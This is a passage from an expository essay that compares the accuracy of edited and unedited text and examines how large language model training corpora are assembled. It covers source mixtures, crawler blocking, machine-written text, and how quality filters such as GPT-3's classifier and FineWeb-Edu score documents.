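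*Nature* refused to retract the article. Its editors replied that the experts did not know which encyclopedia they were reading, so any mistakes they made should have affected both about equally. This answers the complaint about unchecked criticisms better than the complaint about excerpts. If *Nature* shortened *Britannica*'s articles more than Wikipedia's, the experts would have overcounted *Britannica*'s omissions, and the true gap would be wider than a third.

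The comparison covers 42 scientific subjects, which probably attract Wikipedia's better-informed volunteers. It also compares two kinds of edited text, because Wikipedia, unlike an ordinary website, had rules about sources and thousands of people enforcing them.

### Before and after peer review

Preprints largely avoid the problem that good publications also attract good writers. A preprint is a scientific paper that its authors put online before a journal's reviewers approve it. If a journal later publishes the paper, a researcher can compare two versions of it by the same people.

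In *Comparing published scientific journal articles to their pre-print versions* (2018), Klein, Broadwell and colleagues used software to compare the titles, abstracts and main text of thousands of published papers, mostly in physics and mathematics, with those of their preprints. One of their measures of similarity was edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. In most cases the published version was almost the same as the preprint.

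Review and copy editing usually change few words, but even a small change can correct a serious error. Changing a dose from 100 milligrams to 10 alters a single character, as does changing 1951 to 1950. A journal could therefore correct the worst mistake in a paper while barely changing the similarity score between the unedited and edited versions.

For *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature* (2020), Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues had people read papers and use a questionnaire to check whether each one reported the details needed to judge the study, such as how the sample size was chosen. They compared 76 preprints with 76 journal articles by other authors, and the journal articles reported 5.0 percentage points more of the required items. They also compared 56 preprints with their own published versions, which reported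 4.7 points more.

The second comparison is more useful because it compares text by the same authors. The gain of about five points is real but small, and it may partly come from authors improving their own work while they wait. The gain is also in completeness, which belongs more to normative quality than to reliability, since a paper can describe its methods in full and still reach a false conclusion.

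*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of papers from early 2020 as preprints and as published articles. The conclusions changed noticeably in 17.2 percent of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2 percent of those on other subjects. Most of these changes did not overturn the paper's main finding.

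All the paired comparisons leave out papers that journals rejected, because a preprint that no journal accepts has no published version to compare it with. Bad preprints of this kind usually stay online. Peer review may keep errors out of journals mainly by rejecting bad papers, and these studies cannot measure that effect.

### Health advice on the open web

Researchers have studied ordinary web pages most in medicine, where doctors can compare a page with accepted advice. In *Googling children's health*, Scullard, Peacock and Davies (2010) searched Google for five questions, including whether the MMR vaccine causes autism and how to put a baby down to sleep, and read the first 100 results for each. Of the 500 pages, 39 percent gave the right answer, 11 percent gave a wrong one and about half gave none. Among the pages that gave an answer, 78 percent were right.

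The figures of 22 percent for wrong answers and 48 percent for flawed newspaper stories do not show that the web is more accurate than the press, because the doctors checked one answer per page, while the sources could mark any fact in a story. Even within medicine, the result depends heavily on the standard used. Impicciatore and colleagues (1997) found that only four of 41 web pages on treating a child's fever at home closely followed the main recommendations in published guidelines.

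Scullard and colleagues compared different kinds of site by the same standard. Government sites were always right, but news sites, most of which presumably had editors, gave correct advice in only 55 percent of cases, well below the average. Editors therefore do not seem to account for the difference in accuracy. One reason might be the query about MMR, since British newspapers had spent years reporting a link with autism as an open question. An editor without medical training could have checked every name and quotation in such an article and still left the false suggestion in.

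### The size of the gap

The evidence modestly favors edited text. The Swiss newspapers had flawed stories about 1.25 times as often as the American ones, and Wikipedia had about 1.3 times as many inaccuracies per entry as *Britannica*. Peer review added roughly five percentage points to the completeness of a paper. The Swiss figure could be due to stricter sources, and the peer review figure measures completeness rather than accuracy, so the encyclopedia comparison is the best evidence of a difference in accuracy, despite *Britannica*'s objections.

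All of these comparisons use text that someone other than its author checked or was likely to check. Swiss reporters read each other's articles, Wikipedia's volunteers correct each other, and scientists write preprints knowing that reviewers will probably read them. The gap in errors between a newspaper and a personal website may well be larger than a quarter or a third, but much of it would come from differences in the authors' knowledge and motives, which a copy editor would not remove.

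## Audits of what training corpora contain

The documentation of a training corpus usually lists its sources, such as web pages, books and Wikipedia, and the amount of text from each. It rarely records whether anyone edited a document. If source i supplies a share wᵢ of the corpus, and editors handled a fraction eᵢ of that source, the edited share of the whole corpus is

E = Σ wᵢeᵢ.

Developers who document their corpora publish the share of text that comes from each source. Estimates of how much of each source was edited are mostly guesswork, and a source's name can be a poor guide.

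### Books that nobody had to edit

BookCorpus, the collection of self-published novels that Google used for BERT, shows how far off a guess about a corpus's contents can be. Researchers from the University of Toronto and MIT built it in 2014 to match film subtitles with passages from books, and OpenAI later used it for its early GPT models. Hardly anyone had looked closely at its contents until Bandy and Vincent obtained the original files for *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021).

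BookCorpus's makers reported 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different ones, some in as many as five copies, along with 98 empty files. All the books came from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own e-books, and the makers took only free books of at least 20,000 words. Romance made up 26 percent of the collection, fantasy 14 percent and a category called Vampires 5 percent. Very little of it was nonfiction. A notice telling readers who hadn't bought the book to buy a copy appeared 788 times.

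Some of these authors may have hired an editor, but nobody else had to approve a book before publication. Anyone who assumed BookCorpus was edited text because it contained books would have put e near 1, when it was probably near 0.

Later collections contained more books from commercial publishers. Books3, part of a corpus called the Pile, came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, and was almost ten times the size of the corpus's next largest book collection, according to *The Pile* (2021). Gururangan and colleagues found that its most common authors were American and British writers such as Danielle Steel, especially writers of romances, mysteries and children's books. Their publishers presumably paid for copy editing, though most book publishers leave fact-checking to the author. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on two collections called Books1 and Books2, which *Language Models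 are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes only as "internet-based".

### Shares of books and news

The next table gives the share of each corpus that came from web pages, books and news. A newspaper article that a crawler picked up counts as a web page. The corpora from before 2022 are only of historical interest, because developers have long since replaced the models they trained on them.

WebText, the Reddit-based corpus behind GPT-2, used a post's score as a sign that people had found the link interesting or useful, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Google's C4 was a cleaned-up version of one month of Common Crawl, and *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) puts it at about 750 gigabytes. Google's sister company DeepMind published the mixture of training data for its Gopher model in *Scaling Language Models*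 (2021).

| Corpus | Year | Web pages | Books | News as a separate source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 2014 | none | 100%, self-published | none |
| WebText (GPT-2) | 2019 | 100%, linked from Reddit | none | none |
| C4 | 2019 | 100% | none | none |
| GPT-3's mixture | 2020 | 82% | 16% | none |
| The Pile | 2021 | 28% | at least 12% | none |
| Gopher's mixture | 2021 | 57% | 28.5% | 9.5% |
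| Common Pile, as weighted for training | 2025 | 9% | 4% | 0.04% |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 2025 | 76% | none | none |
| Institutional Books | 2025 | none | 100%, mostly 1820–1920 | none |

Of the mixed corpora, Gopher's had by far the largest share of books and news. DeepMind tried seven sets of weights and kept the one that did well across its tests. That mix had 30 percent books and 10 percent news. DeepMind then scaled the weights down slightly to make room for Wikipedia and computer code.

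The newer mixed corpora fall far short of that, largely because of their size. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) describes a collection of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's libraries, a total of 242 billion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so these volumes could have supplied about four fifths of its training text. Dolma 3 Mix, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its Olmo 3 models, has 5.93 trillion tokens (*Olmo 3*, 2025), and the same volumes would make up about 4 percent of it.

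The Harvard volumes are also old. Of those with a usable date, 89 percent appeared between 1820 and 1920, before *Time* set up its research department. Some are probably carefully argued but out of date, like Maxwell's article on the ether.

Scanning also adds errors. Software reads the words from an image of the page and might misread 1950 as 1956, so even a well-checked book can enter the corpus with mistakes its editor never saw. The developers of a Slovene model got old newspapers, books and journals from the national library, mostly as scans. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes this material as their largest scanned collection and the hardest to convert.

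### Repeating the good sources

A developer can make up for a shortage of edited text by repeating it. GPT-3 trained on the average Wikipedia article 3.4 times and the average Common Crawl page 0.44 times, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

Suppose the ten documents about le Carré's father are Common Crawl pages, seven with the right year and three with the wrong one, and that Wikipedia also has the right year. With equal weights, the model would give the wrong year a probability of 3/11, or 27 percent. With GPT-3's weights of 0.44 for Common Crawl and 3.4 for Wikipedia, the right year counts for 7 × 0.44 + 3.4 = 6.48 and the wrong one for 3 × 0.44 = 1.32, so the probability of the wrong year falls to 17 percent.

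Wikipedia gets a much smaller boost in Dolma 3 Mix than in GPT-3's training mix. Dolma 3 Mix contains 68 percent of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text available to the developers and 55 percent of the web text, so the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text was sampled at about 1.2 times the rate of web text. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04 percent of the mix, while Wikipedia alone made up 3 percent of GPT-3's. The Allen Institute reasoned that a small source, however valuable, may have little effect at this stage of training and is better saved for a later one. It did repeat web pages that a quality classifier had scored highly.

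*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus made up only of text in the public domain or under an open license. About a third of the training mixture is scientific writing, much of it peer-reviewed. Another fifth is online discussion, mainly from question-and-answer sites and programming projects. News makes up 0.04 percent of the mixture, even with each article repeated six times, presumably because few newspapers let others reuse their work freely. The 20 news sources include the fact-checking outlets Alt News, Factly and ZimFact, but also Tasnim, an Iranian news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards.

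These weights help only with text that a developer has labeled by source. Three quarters of the text in Dolma 3 Mix is web pages from Common Crawl. Those pages would add about 4 percentage points to E if editors had handled 5 percent of them, and about 23 if editors had handled 30 percent. Any estimate of E for this corpus therefore depends mainly on which websites the pages came from.

### Which websites the text comes from

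News sites are the largest sources of documents in OpenWebText, the public imitation of WebText. The BBC and *The Guardian* each supply 1.5 percent of documents, followed by *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and Reuters. Gururangan and colleagues wrote that mainstream news forms the "overwhelming majority" of the corpus, but their table doesn't establish this, because the ten largest sites together supply only about 11 percent of documents.

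They also found that 1 percent of the 311,000 domains, or about 3,100 sites, supply 75 percent of the documents. Blogging platforms such as Tumblr and Medium are among the most common, as are sports and technology sites.

Reddit users chose those links, and the most frequent domains in Common Crawl are quite different. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists them as of December 2025. They include the blog host blogspot.com, Wikipedia, eBay, the fan site Fandom and the European Union's official site, none of which is a news publisher. The list probably makes news look scarcer than it is, because news is spread over thousands of publishers, while blogspot.com counts as one domain despite hosting a huge number of separate blogs.

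In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted the tokens in C4 from each website and found, to their surprise, that the largest source was Google's patent search site. The top 25 also included Wikipedia, *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, Al Jazeera, several publishers of scientific journals, the document-sharing site Scribd and the stock-tip site Fool.com. A corpus with no separate news source can therefore contain a good deal of news.

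The text in C4, a training corpus drawn from the web, is mostly fairly recent. Dodge and colleagues looked up a million of its web addresses in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of pages, and estimated that 92 percent of the pages were written between 2011 and 2019. By then, American newspapers had already lost many of their copy editors. The estimate is rough because the archive had indexed only about 65 percent of the addresses, and it sometimes indexed a page months after it appeared.

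Dodge and colleagues also found a difference in tone between sources. They counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Across C4, 73.2 percent of these words were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7 percent near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. In articles from *The New York Times* the gap was 4.5 points, and in those from Al Jazeera there was none. These are only two publishers, and their subjects and readers may explain how they differ from the rest of C4 as much as their editing does. But the figures show that the mix of sources can change how a corpus describes people as well as which facts it contains.

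*The Washington Post* published an audit of C4 in April 2023. It found material tied to white supremacy, propaganda and conspiracy theories, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026). The *Post* also let readers look up any site. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *7 items tagged “washingtonpost”* (2023) that his blog ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001 percent of the total. A single unedited site contributes very little text to a corpus of this size, but there are millions of them.

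### What closed laboratories disclose

These audits were possible because somebody had released or rebuilt the corpus. DeepMind did not release Gopher but did publish its training mixture, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-3. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. In August 2025 it released the two GPT-OSS models, which anyone can download. Stoltz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described these models' training data as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

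Outsiders can partly infer what text a developer used by examining its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers build the tokenizer before training a model. The usual method starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair, so the order of the merges depends on the text used. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) works backward from that order and estimates that the text used to build GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 62.6 percent code, 27.3 percent web text and 6.8 percent books. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, it estimates 7.4 percent books.

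If these figures are right, books had a smaller share than in GPT-3's mixture but a much larger one than in Dolma 3's. However, the figures describe the text used to train the tokenizer, and a developer can train the model on a different mixture. They also have the same problem as BookCorpus, because the word "books" covers self-published novels as well as histories from university presses.

### Which sites turn crawlers away

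Publishers have begun to shut crawlers out, which could change the mix of sites in future corpora. A publisher can list crawlers by name in a file called robots.txt and request that each fetch only certain pages. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied whether reliable and unreliable sites use this file differently.

The researchers took their sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades whole websites for accuracy and political bias. They classified 3,369 sites with high or very high ratings for factual reporting as reputable, and 710 with low or very low ratings as misinformation. They downloaded each site's robots.txt file from computers in seven locations around the world and searched it for the names of 63 AI crawlers and related programs, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot.

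Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation ones. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, and misinformation sites named 0.77. Among all working sites, including those with no robots.txt file and therefore no rules for crawlers, the shares were 58 and 7 percent.

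Old copies in the Internet Archive show how quickly reputable sites began barring AI crawlers. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23 percent of them barred at least one. The figure rose to 50 percent by January 2024 and nearly 60 percent by May 2025. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites barring at least one crawler rose from 4.6 to 9.2 percent.

Of the crawlers listed, CCBot matters most for public corpora because so many developers start from Common Crawl. The share of reputable sites blocking it rose from 4.8 to 48.3 percent, while the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 1.0 to 3.1 percent. If an unrestricted crawl would collect ten pages from reputable sites for every page from a misinformation site, the ratio would fall to about 5.3 to one at the higher blocking rates, assuming that the sites blocking CCBot are of typical size and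 that the crawler obeys them.

The actual effect is uncertain. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and the researchers didn't check whether they did, though they cite earlier work that found the major ones generally obey it. They also couldn't see what entered any company's corpus. They compared only the two ends of a scale, using ratings that involve human judgment and cover mainly English-language sources. Most personal websites and forums are on neither list.

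A new rule also doesn't affect pages that a crawler has already saved. Dolma 3 uses 104 Common Crawl releases, the latest from December 2024, and many of their pages date from before publishers began to object. In 2023 *The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove 16 million articles. Stoltz and colleagues write that Common Crawl seemed to comply, but that an investigator for *The Atlantic* later reported that many of the articles were still there.

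Some sites go further than a robots.txt file and refuse to send pages to any program that identifies itself as an AI crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. They found that 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites refused requests made as ClaudeBot, while 18.0 and 10.2 percent refused those made as Anthropic-AI. For these two crawlers, the gap between reputable and misinformation sites seems to be much smaller in actual access than in robots.txt files.

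Fact-checking outlets block AI crawlers less often than newspapers do. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 62.8 percent of the organizations said they did not block AI crawlers, 14.6 percent said they did and 22.6 percent were unsure. Even if all the unsure ones were blocking crawlers, the total would be 37 percent, well below the 60 percent of reputable news sites. The comparison is loose, because the network surveyed organizations while the robots.txt researchers read the files themselves. But 96.4 percent of the organizations also use no paywall. Future crawls may therefore contain more articles that rebut false claims, relative to ordinary news reports that got the facts right in the first place.

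### Deals, purchases and scanned books

A publisher can block crawlers and still sell its archive to an AI company, so its robots.txt file can't show whether a model learned from its articles. Only 2.9 percent of fact-checking organizations had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5 percent the year before, and 24.8 percent said that others needed permission or had to pay to reuse their work. Large newspapers have more to sell, so these figures probably don't represent the news business as a whole.

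Developers can also get edited text from books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for using their books to train Claude. A US district court ruled that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that this did not excuse the use of pirated copies. Stoltz and colleagues summarize the decision as saying that there would have been no issue if Anthropic had paid for the books. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026, according to "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (The Rio Times, November 2026).

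Under that ruling, a company can buy printed books, scan them and train a model on them, though other courts may disagree. If the ruling stands, companies with enough money can use recent books from professional publishers, while the makers of open corpora, who want to give their data away, can use only books from before 1929 and the few newer ones with open licenses. The public audits may therefore underestimate how much edited text the leading models learn from.

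Developers may want books for reasons other than their editing. The makers of the Pile included Books3 because books help with research on long-range context and with "coherent storytelling". Cargnelutti and colleagues suggest that the Harvard volumes, most of which have at least 100 pages, would suit models that handle long documents. A long self-published novel might serve either purpose just as well.

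### Text that no person wrote

Some of the text in a corpus may never have been written or read by a person. Dodge and colleagues found an early example in C4, whose largest source is Google's patent site. The site uses software to translate foreign patents into English, and more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require another language. That figure is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, because some of these offices also accept English versions from the applicant. For some older patents, one program read the scanned page and another translated the result. A patent examiner had presumably read the original, but quite possibly nobody had checked the English text.

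Dodge and colleagues expected the share of machine-written text to grow, and some developers now add it on purpose. MixtureVitae, a corpus of 211 billion tokens, includes web pages that a language model has rephrased, as well as machine-written math and coding exercises. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, explain that conversations and worked-out reasoning are hard to find under permissive licenses. Kandpal and colleagues, however, avoided collections of machine-written text when building the Common Pile because the legal status of such text was unclear. They could hardly have excluded it completely, since their Common Crawl pages run into 2024 and a web page is seldom labeled as chatbot-written.

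AI-generated text can also appear under the name of an established newspaper. The McClatchy chain started using AI content the same year it laid off editors. Ratings of whole websites, such as those from Media Bias/Fact Check, would not distinguish such articles from those that a reporter wrote and an editor checked.

To measure how common unlabeled machine-written text is, researchers have to rely on detectors, programs that guess whether a person or a model wrote something. Even a small error rate can distort the result. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a fraction f of human articles and misses a fraction m of machine-written ones. If the true share of machine-written articles is p, the share it flags is

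q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, and so p = (q − f)/(1 − m − f).

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 4 percent of human-written articles and misses 10 percent of machine-written ones. If it flags 50 percent of a sample of web pages, the true machine-written share is about 53 percent, close to the detector's estimate. If it flags 5 percent of a sample of newspaper articles, the true share is only about 1.2 percent, and people wrote roughly four out of five of the flagged articles.

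## What automated quality filters reward

No developer could pay people to read billions of web pages, so developers use software to choose which pages a model will learn from. The quality filter, which accepts some documents and rejects others, is the step closest to an editor's work. Editors turned articles down for being dull, badly written or wrong, and sometimes, like Mr. Gates, for lack of space. A filter can use only what a program can measure in the text, and there is no simple measure of factual accuracy.

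The crudest filters count simple features of a document. DeepMind's rules for Gopher drop documents that are too short, repeat themselves or lack common words such as "the" and "with". *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl that also excludes pages on which 12 percent or fewer of the lines end in a punctuation mark. According to *Olmo 3*, rules like these cut the Allen Institute's pool of 252.6 billion documents by 76 percent. They remove menus, spam and broken pages, some of which presumably contain false claims, but they do not assess what a page claims.

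### The filter behind GPT-3

OpenAI wanted a more selective method for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* explains that the company used a two-step filter on Common Crawl, based on similarity to reference corpora it considered high quality.

A classifier learns to distinguish a reference corpus from ordinary Common Crawl text. The reference corpus includes Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Nobody grades individual documents. The classifier learns which words and phrases are more common in each source, then gives every new document a score s between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the document came from the reference corpus.

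Second, the filter draws a random number X from a Pareto distribution with shape 9, and keeps the document if X is greater than 1 − s. Most numbers from this distribution are close to zero, and a few are much larger. The chance that X exceeds a given value x is (1 + x)⁻⁹, so the chance of keeping a document is

P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹.

| Score s | Chance of keeping the document |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
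| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |

A fixed cutoff would remove every low-scoring document, while the random draw lets a few through. If the crawl has 10,000 documents that score 0.1 and 100 that score 0.9, the filter keeps an average of 31 from the first group and 42 from the second.

The formula above assumes a Pareto distribution whose draws start at zero. OpenAI's rule uses this version because it calls a function from NumPy, a standard programming library. In the textbook version every draw is at least 1, so X would always exceed 1 − s and the filter would keep everything. The Pile team used the same rule with its own classifier. *The Pile* reports that this kept 59 percent of documents at shape 1, 24 percent at shape 3 and 6 percent at shape 9. The team chose 3 because it left them with the amount of text they needed. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering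 of Text Data* (2021) tested several shapes and found that very strict filtering can make the resulting models worse.

Of the ten documents about le Carré's father, seven have the right year and three have the wrong one. Suppose the seven are chatty personal pages that score 0.5 and the three are polished articles that score 0.9. The filter then keeps an average of 0.18 personal pages and 1.27 articles, which raises the wrong year's share from 30 to 87 percent. If instead the seven are the polished articles and the three are the chatty pages, the wrong year's share falls to about 3 percent. The filter's effect on accuracy therefore depends on how closely a polished style goes with getting the facts right.

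### What the filter made of school newspapers

OpenAI did not release its filter, so Gururangan and colleagues built a copy. They trained a classifier on 240 million words drawn equally from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and Books3, and another 240 million from Common Crawl. The classifier labeled 91.7 percent of test documents correctly.

"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" tested a quality filter on student journalism, because a school's address can be matched to US census data on the people who live nearby. The study collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 from the websites of 1,410 American high schools. The filter generally scored these articles lower than professional news, as one would expect of a classifier trained on professional writing.

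Quality scores depended heavily on subject. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, with length and pronouns held constant. Sports articles scored 25 points higher than food articles. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. An editor might also prefer a piece about an election to a restaurant review, but would hardly consider the review less reliable because its writer used "I".

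Gururangan and colleagues then compared average scores across 968 schools. Schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, as did larger schools. They estimated each effect while holding the others constant:

- An area with no rural residents scored 6.9 points higher than an entirely rural one.
- An increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a college degree went with one extra point.
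- Doubling the median home value also went with one extra point.
- So did quadrupling the number of students.

Each effect is modest, and together these factors explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools. They can still add up to a large difference between a rich suburb and a poor rural county. The schools all used the same website template, so they were not a random sample. Nobody checked the students' facts, so this comparison can't rule out that better-funded schools may have closer supervision and fewer mistakes.

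### Reliable and unreliable news outlets

Gururangan and colleagues separately tested whether the filter favored accurate text. They ran it on articles from popular news sources rated for factuality by Media Bias/Fact Check, using about 9,900 articles from outlets with high ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones. They found no statistically detectable difference between the two groups' scores (p = 0.085).

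This null result is unlikely to be due to a small sample. The test used here, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, compares the share of articles in each group that score below each possible cutoff and finds the largest gap. With samples of this size, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of about 1.9 percentage points. So if 40 percent of the articles from reliable outlets passed a given cutoff, between about 38 and 42 percent of those from unreliable outlets would pass. The true gap could be somewhat larger, because articles from the same outlet resemble each other, so 17,600 of them carry less information than 17,600 unrelated ones.

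However, the ratings apply to whole outlets, while a filter acts on individual articles. An unreliable outlet may publish many accurate weather reports and sports results, and about half the stories in reputable American newspapers had a factual error. Suppose 90 percent of articles from high-rated outlets are essentially accurate, compared with 60 percent from low-rated ones. If accurate articles passed the filter more often than inaccurate ones by d percentage points, the pass rates of the two groups of outlets would differ by only 0.3d points. An observed gap of 1.9 points would then fit a preference of about 6 points for accurate articles. The result is therefore consistent with a weak preference for accuracy, but not a strong one.

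The comparison also covers only news outlets, so the filter might still make a corpus more accurate overall by removing spam, advertisements for miracle cures and other text that looks nothing like journalism. But the filter does little to keep out a fabricated story that looks like a news article. Its developers may have hoped that text resembling edited text would be about as reliable, but there was almost no sign of this among news outlets.

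Two smaller tests suggest that the filter responds mostly to subject and genre. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' grades but varied greatly with the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements oversell products scored far above essays about group travel, which tend to include personal experiences. The filter also scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below Pulitzer-winning nonfiction and novels, and below the self-published fiction in BookCorpus.

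### Whose websites filters remove

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million ordinary websites through their "about" pages, where the owners say who they are. They picked one other page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it, including a copy of GPT-3's filter, DeepMind's rules and several programs that detect whether text is in English.

Suppose a developer keeps only the top-scoring tenth of web pages. If subject and author made no difference, every group would keep a tenth of its pages. When a copy of GPT-3's quality filter scored the pages, news and media sites kept 27 percent of theirs, and people who called themselves correspondents kept 38 percent. Removing the bottom-scoring tenth instead cut 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 23 percent of real estate agents' pages. Yet a home inspector would probably write more accurately about faulty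 wiring than a correspondent would.

Individuals' pages did better than organizations' under nearly all the filters Lucy and colleagues tested. They had expected the opposite, since organizations can more easily afford professional editing. DeepMind's rules, for example, removed 28.3 percent of organizations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. Organizations' pages were often short, repetitive lists of products, so a filter could remove a company's professionally proofread catalog and keep an unedited personal blog.

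One of the ten filters used a reference corpus that people had chosen partly for its reliability. For its LLaMA model, Meta trained a classifier on pages that Wikipedia cites as references, so Wikipedia's volunteers had already done some of the gatekeeping. In the test by Lucy and colleagues, a classifier of this kind placed 28 percent of the pages from news and media sites in its top-scoring tenth, and removed a disproportionate share of blogs. Among pages on the same subject, it was also the only filter that did not remove organizations' pages more often. But the classifier learns only how such sources tend to be worded, and cannot judge whether a source supports a claim, as a Wikipedia editor can. The study did not measure whether the pages the classifier kept were more accurate.

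A filter's results depend on its method as well as its reference corpus. A classifier trained on Wikipedia ranked subjects quite differently from a program that scores text by how predictable it is to a small language model trained on Wikipedia, with a correlation of 0.38. Two developers could therefore both say they had selected text resembling Wikipedia and end up with different corpora.

### Grades from a language model

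Newer filters often use a language model to grade text. The best-known example is the filter that produced FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the FineWeb corpus. Llama 3, a model from Meta, graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their educational value. Grading trillions of tokens this way would have cost too much, so a much smaller model, trained to imitate those grades, scored the whole corpus. Keeping only the pages that scored at least 3 reduced the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, about 9 percent of the original.

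*The FineWeb Datasets* prints the grading instructions in full. A page gets points for educational relevance, fit with a school curriculum, coherence, clear style, and detailed reasoning. Accuracy is not one of the criteria, so a clear, coherent lesson that gives the wrong year for an election can meet all of them, though Llama 3 might still lower the grade of a page with an obvious mistake.

The small model has an F1 score, which combines the errors it makes in each direction, of about 82 percent when its judgments of which pages reach the threshold are compared with Llama 3's. No published test seems to have compared FineWeb-Edu's grades with the accuracy of the pages. The dataset's makers chose the threshold by training models on the pages kept at different thresholds and comparing the models' benchmark scores.

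The instructions for FineWeb-Edu focus on primary and middle school so that Llama 3 wouldn't favor highly technical pages such as research abstracts. This could have removed some of the most carefully checked text on the web, but the evidence is mixed. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted the text of academic papers better than one trained on the unfiltered corpus, which suggests that the filter kept more text of that kind, but it was slightly worse at predicting books.

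Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much the scores depend on style. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents to look like Wikipedia articles without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 or 7 percent of the documents went from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. The rewriting had an even larger effect on the scores from two similar Nvidia filters.

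Rewriting can also make a page clearer, so some of the increase may be deserved. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also checked whether the problem came from the small model or from the grades it had learned to imitate. Three students graded each of 100 pages by the same instructions, and on average they gave 0.77 points less than the language model, which suggests that the grades themselves were too generous. These were the pages whose scores had changed the most, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages. The rewriting experiment keeps the facts the same, so changing some of them while keeping the style would test more directly whether truth affects the score, and it would be easy to do.

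The instructions are still in use. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) applies them to other languages, and its only change is to state which language the page is in.

### Reference text from Reddit and a chatbot

DCLM, another widely used filter, goes back to comparing web pages with a reference corpus. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes training a simple classifier on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 ordinary web pages. Half the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written answers to users' requests. The other half were questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with its highest-voted answer.

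None of this reference text had to pass an editor. A text's accuracy can affect its score only indirectly. For that to happen, Reddit users must vote for correct answers or the model behind OpenHermes must write them, and correct answers must also be worded differently from incorrect ones. As with FineWeb-Edu, researchers usually test the filter by measuring how well models trained on the text it selects do on benchmarks.

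*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the reference text is mostly questions and answers rather than encyclopedic or book-style prose. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) argues that the classifier may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality, because its good examples were in question-and-answer form and news appeared among the web pages. If so, a friendly forum answer that wrongly puts le Carré's father in the 1951 election could outscore a fact-checked magazine profile. The GPT-3 filter would probably score the profile higher, because its reference corpus included plenty of news.

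### What a classifier's score measures

Developers often describe these filters as a way of finding more text like the reference corpus. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper first called "The Data-Quality Illusion", show that this is not quite what happens. A perfect classifier, trained on equal amounts of reference and web text, would give document x the score

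s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

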